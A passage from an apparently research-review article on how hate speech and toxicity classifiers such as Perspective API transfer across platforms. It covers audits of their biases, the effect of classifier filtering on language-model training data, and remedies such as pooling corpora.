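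Some of the scores on research corpora are probably too high because the corpora included a model's own training data. This is a clear risk for Nigeria, where the best classifier was trained on NaijaHate, one of the comparison corpora. The same may be true of an Indonesian classifier that scored 90.2% on research corpora and 3.5% on HateDay.

### How much of the fall comes from rarity

A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts in the dataset, so scores from datasets with different shares aren't on the same scale. The weakest English classifier scored 65.9% on HateCheck, 21.7% on research corpora and 0.6% on HateDay. Its HateDay score is little better than chance, since 0.4% of the English tweets there are hateful. Its HateCheck score doesn't show skill either, because most HateCheck sentences are hateful.

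Lower prevalence alone could explain a large drop in average precision. Tonneau and colleagues put the share of hateful posts in English hate speech corpora at 31%. For a rough calculation, suppose a classifier's scores for hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width. An average precision of 59% at a prevalence of 31% would then fall to about 2% at a prevalence of 0.4%, even though the classifier separates the two kinds of post just as well.

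Perspective scored 10.1% on the English tweets, well above 2%, so it seems to have separated hate from ordinary tweets better than from the harmless posts in research corpora. That would make sense if many of those harmless posts were included because they contained a slur or concerned a contentious topic. The calculation depends on the shape of the curves, especially among the highest scores, but it gives no reason to attribute the fall to unfamiliar language.

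The Nigerian study is a cleaner test because the platform, country, definition and raters stayed the same. Tonneau and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,012 tweets, picked partly by keyword and partly with a model that identified likely hate. One of the best classifiers had an average precision of 83% on held-out tweets picked in the same way and 34% on the random sample, where 0.16% of tweets were hateful. By the same calculation, the change in prevalence alone would have lowered its average precision to below 10%.

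The study also compared training corpora using a single language model, XLM-T, and the same random tweets.

| Training corpus | Posts | Average precision on random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | US English posts from Twitter and Gab | 0.6% |
| HSCodeMix | Nigerian tweets about protests and an election | 1.9% |
| HERDPhobia | Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 3.3% |
| NaijaHate | Nigerian tweets about many groups | 22.5% |

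Two of the three corpora that transferred badly came from Nigerian Twitter, so sharing the target's platform and country did not guarantee good transfer. The classifier trained on HERDPhobia had learned to detect hatred of one group and did poorly on other kinds, such as misogyny. The classifier trained on HateXplain gave very high scores to tweets containing a Hausa greeting that means "How are you", because one word in the greeting is spelled like an English antisemitic slur.

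Part of NaijaHate's advantage comes from shared definitions, since the same team wrote the rules for its training and test tweets. The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, but the gap between 22.5% and 3.3% is still far larger than the study's margins of error.

### Offensive tweets near the top

Because hateful tweets are rare, each false alarm matters more. Many of the false alarms in HateDay were offensive tweets, which insult or swear without attacking a group. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. On average, they made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in a sample. They outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking in five of the twelve samples.

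Some false alarms in the top 50 were unavoidable because the Kenyan sample had only 31 hateful tweets, so even a perfect ranking would have included at least 19 others. But the models also confused hateful and offensive tweets, as Davidson's classifier did on its own corpus. A site that bans insults as well as hate speech would count many of these false alarms as correct.

Neutral tweets with high scores were often reports of someone else's hate. In one, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies that might have been hateful, depending on the tweets they responded to.

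### Targeted groups that research neglects

*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) is a review of 492 datasets published up to March 2022, 55% of them drawn at least partly from Twitter. The review covered which targeted groups each dataset's builders named in their definition of hate or accounted for when collecting and labelling posts. Race featured in 38% of the datasets, gender in 35%, religion in 32%, sexuality in 22% and political affiliation in 19%. Race was the most common category in English and German datasets, gender in French and Spanish, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian.

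Political groups were among the most common targets of live hate in HateDay. They accounted for 66% of the hate in German, though none in Arabic. In eight of the twelve samples, political hate made up a much larger share of the hate than of the research. Gender was also often understudied, and religion was often overstudied, although religious hate made up 41% of the hate in India.

Tonneau and colleagues looked at hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores to see which groups the classifiers missed. Attacks on political groups were overrepresented among these tweets in ten of the twelve samples, while attacks based on religion were underrepresented in ten and those based on race in eight. Raters were also more likely to have disagreed about the missed tweets, so some of the misses may reflect debatable labels.

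They then measured how well research matched reality in each language or country. Let a_k be the share of datasets that study group k, and h_k the share of hateful tweets that attack it. The match is the cosine similarity

Σ a_k h_k / [√(Σ a_k²) × √(Σ h_k²)],

which is 1 if the proportions are the same and 0 if research covers only groups that nobody attacked. For example, suppose research divides its attention 40:40:20 between race, religion and politics, while the hate divides 20:10:70. The similarity is then about 0.59.

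This match correlated strongly with detection performance on HateDay (r = 0.76, p = 0.003). The number of labelled posts available did not correlate significantly (r = −0.47, p = 0.127). Tonneau and colleagues conclude that covering the right groups may matter more than having more data.

The evidence for this is limited. With twelve points, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.93 for the first correlation and from about −0.82 to 0.14 for the second. The points also aren't independent, since the English and US samples share research corpora and several models. Kenya's point combines 31 hateful tweets with a research profile based on two datasets.

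Average precision also rises with prevalence, and India had both the highest prevalence and the highest score. A bigger problem is that Perspective was the best model in ten of the twelve samples, and its training data isn't public. The cosine measures what academic datasets cover, which may be quite different from what is in Perspective's training data.

Even academic datasets can differ from what their builders planned. Yu and colleagues searched 15 widely used datasets for words that identify a targeted group. In some datasets, up to 16% of the posts with such a word fell into a category that the builders hadn't planned for. However, the word lists identified the correct target in only 21 of the 33 posts that the researchers checked.

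The 2026 study labelled larger samples from the same day as HateDay under Twitter's own policy, which did not protect political groups. Average prevalence across the eight languages was 0.29%. In English, it was 0.19%, about half the HateDay figure. That drop should have roughly halved average precision, but the best score stayed at about 11%. In German, prevalence fell to a quarter of the HateDay figure, while the best score fell only from 19% to 12%. The models therefore seemed to rank the remaining hate better, as expected if political hate had been lowering their scores. This is only weak evidence, because the English sample contained just 58 hateful tweets and the definition may have changed in other ways.

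### How much people would have to read

No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% in any HateDay sample, and the highest F1 was 0.47, for India. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also considered using the models to choose tweets for human review.

If reviewers read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets, they would find 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. Reading the top 10% would find 70% to 90% in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish, which Perspective doesn't officially support. For a single day, that 10% is 19,300 tweets in Kenya and 5.1 million in English. In the Nigerian study, reading the top 1% (about 9,200 tweets a day) would find 60% of the hateful tweets, and reading the top 10% would find 76%.

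Every hateful tweet counts equally in those figures. In the 2026 study, two thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11% of hateful tweets got 80% of the engagement. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a moderation queue that favoured tweets with both a high hate score and early engagement. They estimate that preventing 80% of the engagement with hate across eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, compared with 16.6% for finding 80% of the hateful tweets. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the queue would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate in the six languages with staffing figures.

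### Newer language models

The two language models in the HateDay comparison, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 (both from 2024, with 8 billion parameters each), averaged under 5% on the random tweets. But the scoring method put them at a disadvantage. Each model judged a tweet three times, and the tweet's score was the share of "hateful" answers, so only four scores were possible and many tweets tied. Perspective could rank the same tweets much more finely.

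Tonneau and colleagues tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on the 2026 samples. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but only with very low precision. The low precision doesn't show that GPT-5.1 is bad at telling hateful tweets from others, because at a prevalence of 0.29%, even a model that caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have a precision of 21%.

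The labels also limit how well any model can score, since the raters agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall and 0.42 in English). GPT-5.1 gave a yes-or-no answer for each tweet, so its average precision can't be compared with Perspective's. No one seems to have published a test of a later model on these tweets. A useful test would have the model give each tweet a graded score, then count the hateful tweets among the 1% it scores highest.

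## Audits of filters in use

Anyone can download a public corpus and check it for bias. But the filters that websites and AI companies run are mostly closed, so outsiders have to submit texts and study the scores. Researchers have audited Perspective more than any other filter.

### Perspective's training data

Jigsaw's work with the Wikimedia Foundation led to both Wulczyn's Wikipedia corpus and Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free online service. According to *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023), Perspective's training comments came from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

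Later versions of Perspective learned from its own traffic. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that Jigsaw first trained on ordinary web pages and about 4.6 billion comments that clients had sent for scoring or partners had shared. Jigsaw then trained it on 38 million labelled records drawn from live traffic, most of them in English, and translated some of the text into other languages. Clients could opt out of having their comments stored, so the source platform was now whichever sites used Perspective and had not opted out, rather than a single site.

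Those 38 million records don't describe every version of Perspective. When Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021, it used the model only for ten new languages and kept the older models for the languages Perspective already covered. The old and new models were about equally good on English comments. The new model scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 97.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the old one.

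At its peak in 2021, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day for clients including the *New York Times* and Vox Media. It also became a standard research tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 to measure online discussion, 61 to grade language models, and 29 to filter their training data. The other 18 were critiques.

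Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not helping clients move to another service.

Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a reference set that was half toxic and half harmless, which complicates every audit. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a comment in such a set has a 70% chance of being toxic. On a site where only 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the same score would mean a chance of about 17%, by Bayes' theorem.

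Second, Jigsaw retrained the models without assigning version numbers. Hartmann, Tonneau and their co-authors cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and others, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 text openings used to test language models. About 10,000 openings had changed from toxic to non-toxic since the first scoring and 232 had changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic had fallen by 49%.

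### Political speech

Some audits test Perspective on text quite unlike the comments it was trained on. Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin (2025) compared its scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of political incivility. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that the best F1 at any threshold in that comparison was 0.33.

Perspective's best F1 of 0.33 is hard to judge without knowing how many of the tweets were uncivil. One possible threshold flags every tweet, which gives a higher F1 the more uncivil tweets there are. Since no threshold scored above 0.33, at most about 20% of the tweets can have been uncivil. At 20%, Perspective would have done no better than flagging everything, but at 5%, flagging everything would score only 0.10, so 0.33 would show some skill.

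The definitions also differ, since a politician can accuse an opponent of treason in language that few raters of online comments would call rude.

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) tests Perspective on television news. According to the AI Incident Database, the researchers used 51 transcripts from *PBS NewsHour*, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox News's *Hannity*. Raters picked out passages that seemed especially civil or uncivil and scored them from 1 to 10 on scales such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. The raters saw significant differences between the three programmes, but Perspective couldn't reliably tell them apart, and its scores were noisy for anything that people rated between civil and borderline.

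This is partly a misuse of the score. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more severely toxic. Two broadcasts can both be almost certainly not toxic and still differ a lot in politeness. Training a model to find comments that drive people out of a discussion does little to teach it that difference, whatever site the comments come from.

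### German tweets

Nogara and colleagues ran Perspective on three collections: about 2.7 million random tweets from eleven European countries, about 2.7 million German and Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, and the opening summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both German and English. The table gives median toxicity scores for the tweets.

| Texts | German | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
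| Random tweets, German-speaking countries and others | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| Vaccine tweets, German and Italian | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| German vaccine tweets and their English translations | 0.132 | 0.012 |

The third row makes it unlikely that the first two arise because people are ruder in German. Machine translation can soften insults, so Nogara and colleagues also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, and the results were similar. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones, even though few encyclopaedia articles are abusive in any language.

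All of these medians are far below any threshold a moderator would use, so the gap at the top of the scale matters more. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a site would remove roughly ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Across all thresholds, the median increase was 430%, which means more than five times as many, though Nogara and colleagues describe it as four times more.

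They also report that the German scores exceed the English ones most for the tweets with the highest German scores (r = 0.9). That correlation is largely built in, because the difference is calculated from the German score. If the English scores were all near zero, the correlation would be close to 1 whatever caused the difference.

Ten values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all tweet scores in German-speaking countries, and no such spikes appeared elsewhere. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained the spikes. A classifier that had learned the habits of one comment section would misjudge some phrases and topics, but it shouldn't give thousands of different tweets exactly the same score. The spikes therefore look more like a technical fault than an effect of the source platform.

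### A Hindi insult and words from seven countries

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) found that Perspective gave a short sentence a toxicity score of 0.97 when it opened with an English obscenity and 0.10 when it opened with the Hindi equivalent in Latin letters. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, compared with 0.17 for "You are a Californian!"

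These are single sentences chosen as illustrations. The study behind them uses 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines.

1. For each country, Ghosh and colleagues listed the words that were unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic, and kept those that were also typical of that country.
2. They put each word in place of "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and recorded how the scores changed.
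3. They grouped words that changed the scores in similar ways.
4. Raters in each country judged how offensive a sample of the words was.

The second step separates words that raise a tweet's score themselves from words that turn up in high-scoring tweets just because those tweets are angry. Replacing "person" with a word of the second kind has little effect on the score.

In India, Perspective gave mildly worded sentences higher scores when they contained certain words, including group names such as "muslim" and "feminist". Indian raters found these words no more offensive than words that had no effect on the score. Other words had only a weak effect, including "presstitute", a local slur for journalists that raters did find offensive.

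In Nigeria, however, raters found the first group of words more offensive than the group that had no effect, so an outsider who called those scores biased would have been partly wrong.

Lees and colleagues list Hindi in Latin letters among the languages for which Perspective had no production-quality model before December 2021, so in their Hindi example, Ghosh and colleagues were testing an English classifier on a word from a language it didn't cover. The example shows what happened to people who mix Hindi and English, as many Indians do online.

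Jigsaw's own tests found the same weakness. On comments from live traffic that mixed languages, the old Perspective ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the larger version of the new model. Some of the mixtures included languages the old service didn't support.

### Five commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. They used test texts from four existing datasets: Civil Comments, HateXplain, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen. SBIC contains real posts that often express hate indirectly. A language model wrote the statements in ToxiGen, and most of the hateful ones contain no slur.

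The table gives the share of harmless texts that each service flagged, then the share of harmful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 54% |
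| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

One figure in the table differs from the paper, which says that OpenAI's service missed 33% of the harmful ToxiGen statements. That can't be right if half the set was harmful, because the published accuracy and false positive rate would then imply a miss rate of about 54%. OpenAI's service had the best ranking of the five on ToxiGen, but at the threshold used it missed about as many harmful statements as Amazon's.

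Perspective missed three quarters of the harmful ToxiGen statements and flagged almost none of the harmless ones. But it scored a random harmful statement higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more harmful ones.

By that ranking measure, Perspective scored 97% on Civil Comments, whose news comments resemble its training data, but only 70% on HateXplain and 74% on SBIC. OpenAI's service scored between 81% and 87% on all four sets. These results hint at an effect of source platform, since we would expect them if Perspective had learned mainly from comment sections.

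There are other explanations. Jigsaw released Civil Comments itself, so Perspective may have been trained on some of the test comments. Hartmann, Oueslati and their co-authors also kept only the Civil Comments texts on which all raters agreed, which are easier to classify. And Amazon's service, whose training data is secret, showed almost the same pattern, scoring 97% on Civil Comments and 73% on SBIC.

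The differences between groups also persisted on familiar text. For each group, the team built a test set in which half the texts were about that group and half came from the whole collection. On Civil Comments, Perspective's ranking score was 98% for Latino people and 95% for people with disabilities, but 87% for Black people and 86% for LGBTQ people.

### Over-flagged groups and missed attacks

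All five services tended to over-flag texts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people, and Google's did so the most. ToxiGen had 200 harmful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400.

Harmless texts about one group may be harder to classify than those about another. To control for this, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues also compared about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the word naming the group, for example a majority group in one and a minority in the other. Most pairs came from templates and the rest from HateXplain. Words for LGBTQ people raised the scores of harmless sentences in every service, and the word "gay" alone raised them by an average of 0.24. Words for Latino and Asian people had little effect, and scores from OpenAI's service changed least overall.

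Google's service over-flagged texts about Muslims, but swapping in the word "Muslim" had no large effect. The team suspects that related words it didn't swap, such as "Islam", caused the errors.

The HateXplain sentences also show how a service could learn such reactions, since 85% of those with one of the neutral identity words were labeled as hate.

Two of the researchers then read 5% of the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain, 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Neutral mentions and factual descriptions of a group made up 22% to 53% of each service's false alarms. Counter-speech, in which people argue against hate, and reclaimed slurs together made up a smaller share, 9% to 16%, though the paper's abstract emphasizes them.

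Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses. Another 8% to 15% named their target with an unusual word or a paraphrase. In 4% to 9%, a positive word such as "lucky" or "brave" seemed to have lowered the score. Attacks on LGBTQ people and people with disabilities went undetected more often than attacks on other groups.

The readers disagreed with the original label, or were unsure about the case, for 19% to 30% of the misses, so not every miss was a real error. Because about half or more of the texts in each set were harmful, none of these rates measures how often a service makes such mistakes on a real site.

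### Filters on the training data of language models

A mistake by a moderation filter hides one post, but the same filter can also determine what text a language model learns from. Before training, developers remove many of the billions of web pages they start with, usually with a list of words, a list of web addresses or a classifier. Each of these tools was made for another purpose or from another kind of text.

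C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, excludes every page that contains any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this filter. The filter had reduced the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words or punctuation marks) to 156 billion.

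The word list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of the others. A rule that removes any page containing a listed word should have this effect, because longer pages have more chances to contain one.

The same arithmetic explains why the rule removes a larger share of pages in some dialects than in others. If each word has a chance p of being on the list, a page of n words survives with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose one community uses a listed word once in 10,000 words and another once in 1,000, and both use these words only in friendly ways. On pages of 427 words, the average length in C4, the rule removes about 4% of the first community's pages and 35% of the second's. Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed pages in African American English and pages about LGBTQ people.

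Filters based on lists of web addresses apply to whole sites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) bases its adult-content filter on a list that schools normally use to control internet access. The list has about 3.7 million adult entries, including social networks where users may post adult material. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that first removes 4.6 million domains, then scores the remaining addresses by the words in them. A developer who uses such a list chooses source platforms directly, and can lose harmless pages because of other content on the same site.

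### A comment classifier applied to web pages

Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on each version. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts for which Perspective rated at least one of the model's 25 continuations as toxic.

| Pages removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
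| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

Perspective gave only 0.6% of the pages in C4 a score of 0.5 or more, meaning more likely toxic than not. Even the mildest filter removed about 25 pages for each of these, and the strictest removed about 130. Small biases in the scores matter at such low thresholds. German tweets had a median score of 0.075 to 0.132, so a filter set at 0.05 would remove most ordinary German tweets.

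Using Perspective both to filter the data and to grade the result is circular, and Hartmann, Tonneau and their co-authors object that it rewards a model for sharing Perspective's mistakes. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also asking people to rate the output, and the raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But rating a model's output doesn't show which kinds of text the model now handles less well. Welbl and colleagues report that toxicity reduction made their models worse at text about marginalised groups and at text in those groups' dialects. C4 had already been filtered with its word list, so these losses added to the ones the list had caused.

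Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured a similar loss without filtering any pretraining data. They took an already trained model, GPT-2, and made it less toxic with four methods, all based on Civil Comments. One method trained it further on harmless comments. The others used a toxicity classifier or a second model to steer GPT-2's output or to pick the least toxic of ten attempts.

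A perplexity of 20 means that a model predicts text about as well as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words each time, so lower is better. One of the steering methods raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

One test of dialect compared GPT-2's perplexity on tweets in African American English with its perplexity on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. Before any change, perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions. With one steering method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

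This is an unusually direct test of how a filter built from news comments treats tweets. Both versions of each tweet are equally far from a news site in topic and format, so the change of platform alone can't explain why one lost so much more. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to raters who misjudge the dialect and to a shortage of harmless examples. Their evidence on the dialect comes from Sap and colleagues, who studied Twitter corpora, so it isn't clear that the same associations exist in Civil Comments.

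Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in the data.

### Why audits can't identify the cause

An audit can establish quite a lot about a closed filter. Changing one word shows that the filter reacts to that word, and translating a tweet shows that it reacts to the language. Neither test shows why it learned to. If Perspective gives a high score to a harmless sentence in African American English, the cause could be any of these:

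- the sites that supplied the comments had few writers who use the dialect
- the builders picked comments in a way that favoured abusive ones
- the raters mistook the dialect for rudeness
- the model has a technical fault, as the German scores suggest

Only the first is clearly an effect of the source platform. The third is well supported in other data. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic. However, Jigsaw never published who its raters were, so Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure such disparities in Perspective but not explain them.

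Outsiders may not know which model they tested. Nogara and colleagues attribute the German scores to Perspective's multilingual model, but German seems to have been one of the languages still on an older model in 2021. Jigsaw planned to move those languages to the multilingual model over time, and outsiders can't tell from the scores whether it had done so by 2022 or 2023.

People with access to the training data can learn more about a filter. Jigsaw's researchers could trace the high score for "I am a gay man" to Perspective's Wikipedia training comments because they could search them. Dodge and colleagues could identify exactly what the word list had removed from C4 because the list is public and they could build C4 without applying it. Nobody outside Jigsaw can examine the billions of comments that Perspective was later trained on in the same way.

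Even a filter's own developers don't always manage to remove its biases. Lees and colleagues added training examples to counter biases against identity terms, then tested the new model on about two million template sentences in twelve languages. In Korean and Japanese, about half the time or more, the model gave harmless sentences containing the word for "homosexual" toxicity scores at least as high as those of toxic sentences without it.

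### The case for Perspective

The long list of faults partly reflects how open Jigsaw was. It published model cards, advice on thresholds, tests of its own biases and papers on its methods, and it gave researchers free access. It also advised clients not to let Perspective remove comments without human review. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, since nobody has comparable evidence about them.

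Perspective often did well in the comparisons that exist. It beat most academic models on random tweets, though it caught few toxic chatbot prompts at its standard threshold. In the audit of five services, it flagged the smallest share of harmless texts on both Civil Comments and ToxiGen.

The old version of Perspective could match models trained on the target platform. Lees and colleagues tested it without further training on tweets from HatEval, the corpus about immigrants and women, and its macro-F1 was 0.520. Other researchers trained a language model on a large collection of tweets and then on HatEval's labelled examples, and it averaged 0.523. Neither score is high, but learning from comments instead of tweets barely lowered Perspective's score here.

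Tests like these will be impossible to repeat once Perspective shuts down. Hartmann, Tonneau and their co-authors have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier with the saved scores, but they can't change a word or translate a sentence and see how the score changes. Most of the open questions about why Perspective made its mistakes will therefore remain unanswered unless Jigsaw releases the models or their training data.

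## Trials of remedies

An audit shows which texts a classifier gets wrong but rarely why. Testing a remedy can reveal more about the cause. If a classifier trained on many platforms works well on a new one, unfamiliar language was probably the main problem. If it still needs labels from the new platform, the definition of harm, the way posts were selected, or the prevalence of harm probably differs too.

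### Pooling many corpora

The simplest remedy is to train one classifier on several corpora at once. *Cross-Platform and Cross-Domain Abusive Language Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2023) says that earlier cross-platform work usually did this, including a 2020 study by Salminen and colleagues. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* reports that pooling makes classifiers more robust even when the amount of data is held constant, so variety helps as well as quantity. But on ToxicChat, a pool of six datasets did worse than the best two of the six alone.

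In the largest trial, Edman and colleagues trained a language model called HIPPO on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets (their table lists 35). They turned each example into a question and answer, such as whether a text should count as "hateful", and kept each dataset's own labels. They tested the model on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. For comparison, they ran the same 4-billion-parameter model without this training and trained nine versions that each left out one of the tested datasets.

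The first row below gives their averages. The other two rows are averages over some of the tasks.

| Tasks | No toxicity training | Tested dataset left out | Tested dataset included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Six with no full equivalent in the other datasets | 40.0 | 43.2 | 70.3 |
| Five that ask only whether a text is harmful | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |

Training on other corpora added 6 points, and adding the tested dataset's own training examples added another 14. Most of the 14 points came from learning new tasks rather than adapting to a new platform, since a model that has never been trained on a task will do badly at it on any platform. The six tasks in the second row account for about 70% of the total gain, and they include sorting sexist posts into finer types and rewriting toxic sentences politely.

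The five yes-or-no tasks are a fairer test, and on them the tested dataset's own examples added 5 points. The five datasets come from Twitter, Facebook, Reddit and Gab, and the pool has other datasets from all four, so leaving one out didn't remove its platform. The 5 points therefore reflect one team's choice of posts and labels, added to plenty of training text from the same site, rather than an effect of the platform.

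Differing definitions also caused problems. Three of the datasets ask whether an offensive post is "targeted". When the model learned the question from the other datasets, its score fell from 63.4 to 44.0 on one, from 72.8 to 66.2 on another and from 33.3 to 29.3 on the third, HatEval. With HatEval's own examples, its score there then rose to 80.0. HatEval counts only attacks on individuals as targeted, so the model had probably learned the wrong rule for it. The difference in prevalence may also have contributed, since about half of HatEval's training examples are targeted, compared with 85% or more in the other two.

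Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, tried to pool corpora without imposing a single definition of hate speech on them. They trained one BERT model with a separate output layer for each of nine corpora. Each output layer can learn its own corpus's definition, while the shared layers learn features that are useful for all nine. For a corpus the model has never seen, the existing output layers can vote on the label, or a new output layer can be trained on the pooled data with all labels reduced to harmful or harmless.

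On seven of the nine corpora, this remedy beat every classifier trained on a single other corpus. Yuan and Rizoiu also found that the corpora that transferred best to each other typically came from the same paper. Their clearest example is Qian's Reddit and Gab corpora, which come from different platforms but share a definition and a keyword list. This suggests that having the same creators can matter more than coming from the same platform.

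### Learning features that all platforms share

A classifier trained on pooled sources can still learn patterns specific to each one, such as treating talk about Wikipedia edits as a sign that a comment is harmless. Several methods try to prevent this by steering the classifier towards features that predict toxicity across sources.

Khondaker and his co-authors' method, SCL-Fish, looks for training steps that help on every platform. A small step based on platform 1 changes the model's weights by −αG₁, where α is the step size and G₁ the gradient of the loss on that platform. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on platform 2 by

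−α G₁ · G₂.

If the product G₁ · G₂ is positive, learning from one platform also reduces errors on the other. If it is negative, the model is learning something that holds on one platform and misleads on the other. SCL-Fish favours positive products without having to calculate them:

1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Train the copy briefly on a few posts from the first platform, then on a few from the second, and so on.
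3. Move the original model part of the way towards the copy.
4. Mix posts from all platforms, and adjust the model so that abusive posts get similar internal representations wherever they come from, and harmless posts get different ones.

Khondaker and colleagues trained on comments from Wikipedia, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube and tested on eight other corpora. Their method, SCL-Fish, had an average macro-F1 of 65.4, compared with 64.7 for simply pooling the same training data, so most of the benefit came from pooling.

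The classifier's lowest score was 55.3, on a corpus of posts from Twitter and Facebook, two platforms it had been trained on. Khondaker and colleagues take this as evidence that posts can differ a lot even within a platform. But their version of the corpus has 18,331 posts, while Edman's table gives about 7,000 for the English part. The corpus also exists in German and Hindi, so they may have tested an English classifier on posts in those languages, which could explain the low score.

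Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *PEACE*, chose the shared features by hand. They argue that negative sentiment and aggression go with hate on every platform, so a classifier should concentrate on the words that carry them. PEACE works like this:

1. Two existing models, one trained to recognise sentiment and the other aggression, read the post. Their weights stay fixed.
2. The last layer of each model shows how much attention it pays to each word, which gives two lists of weights.
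3. A small network merges the two lists into one.
4. A third model, which is learning to detect hate, multiplies its representation of each word by the merged weight. A final layer then predicts whether the post is hateful.

Taken literally, the published formulas give the words less influence than this description suggests. The final layer takes as input only the position that summarizes the whole post, so the two cues reach it as a single number that scales the summary.

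Sheth and colleagues trained PEACE on each of five corpora and tested it on the others. They report gains of 3% to 6% over earlier methods. Averaged over the 20 transfers, PEACE had a macro-F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the best single competitor. It averaged 0.87 when tested on the same corpus it was trained on, so switching to a different corpus still lowered its score by about 17 points.

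PEACE may work partly because it brings in more labelled data, much as pooling does, so it isn't clear that the sentiment and aggression cues themselves explain the gain. The two models that supply these cues do help, since scores fell by 5% to 13% without either cue. But both had already been trained on many labelled social media posts, and the researchers call aggression and hate "very similar tasks".

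PEACE was also tested within Facebook, on a corpus that covers hate against migrants and against LGBTQ people. When trained on one group and tested on the other, it scored 0.78 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. When trained on the four other corpora and tested on the whole Facebook corpus, it averaged 0.60. In these tests, changing the targeted group seems to have mattered less than changing the corpus, which also changed the platform, sampling and labels.

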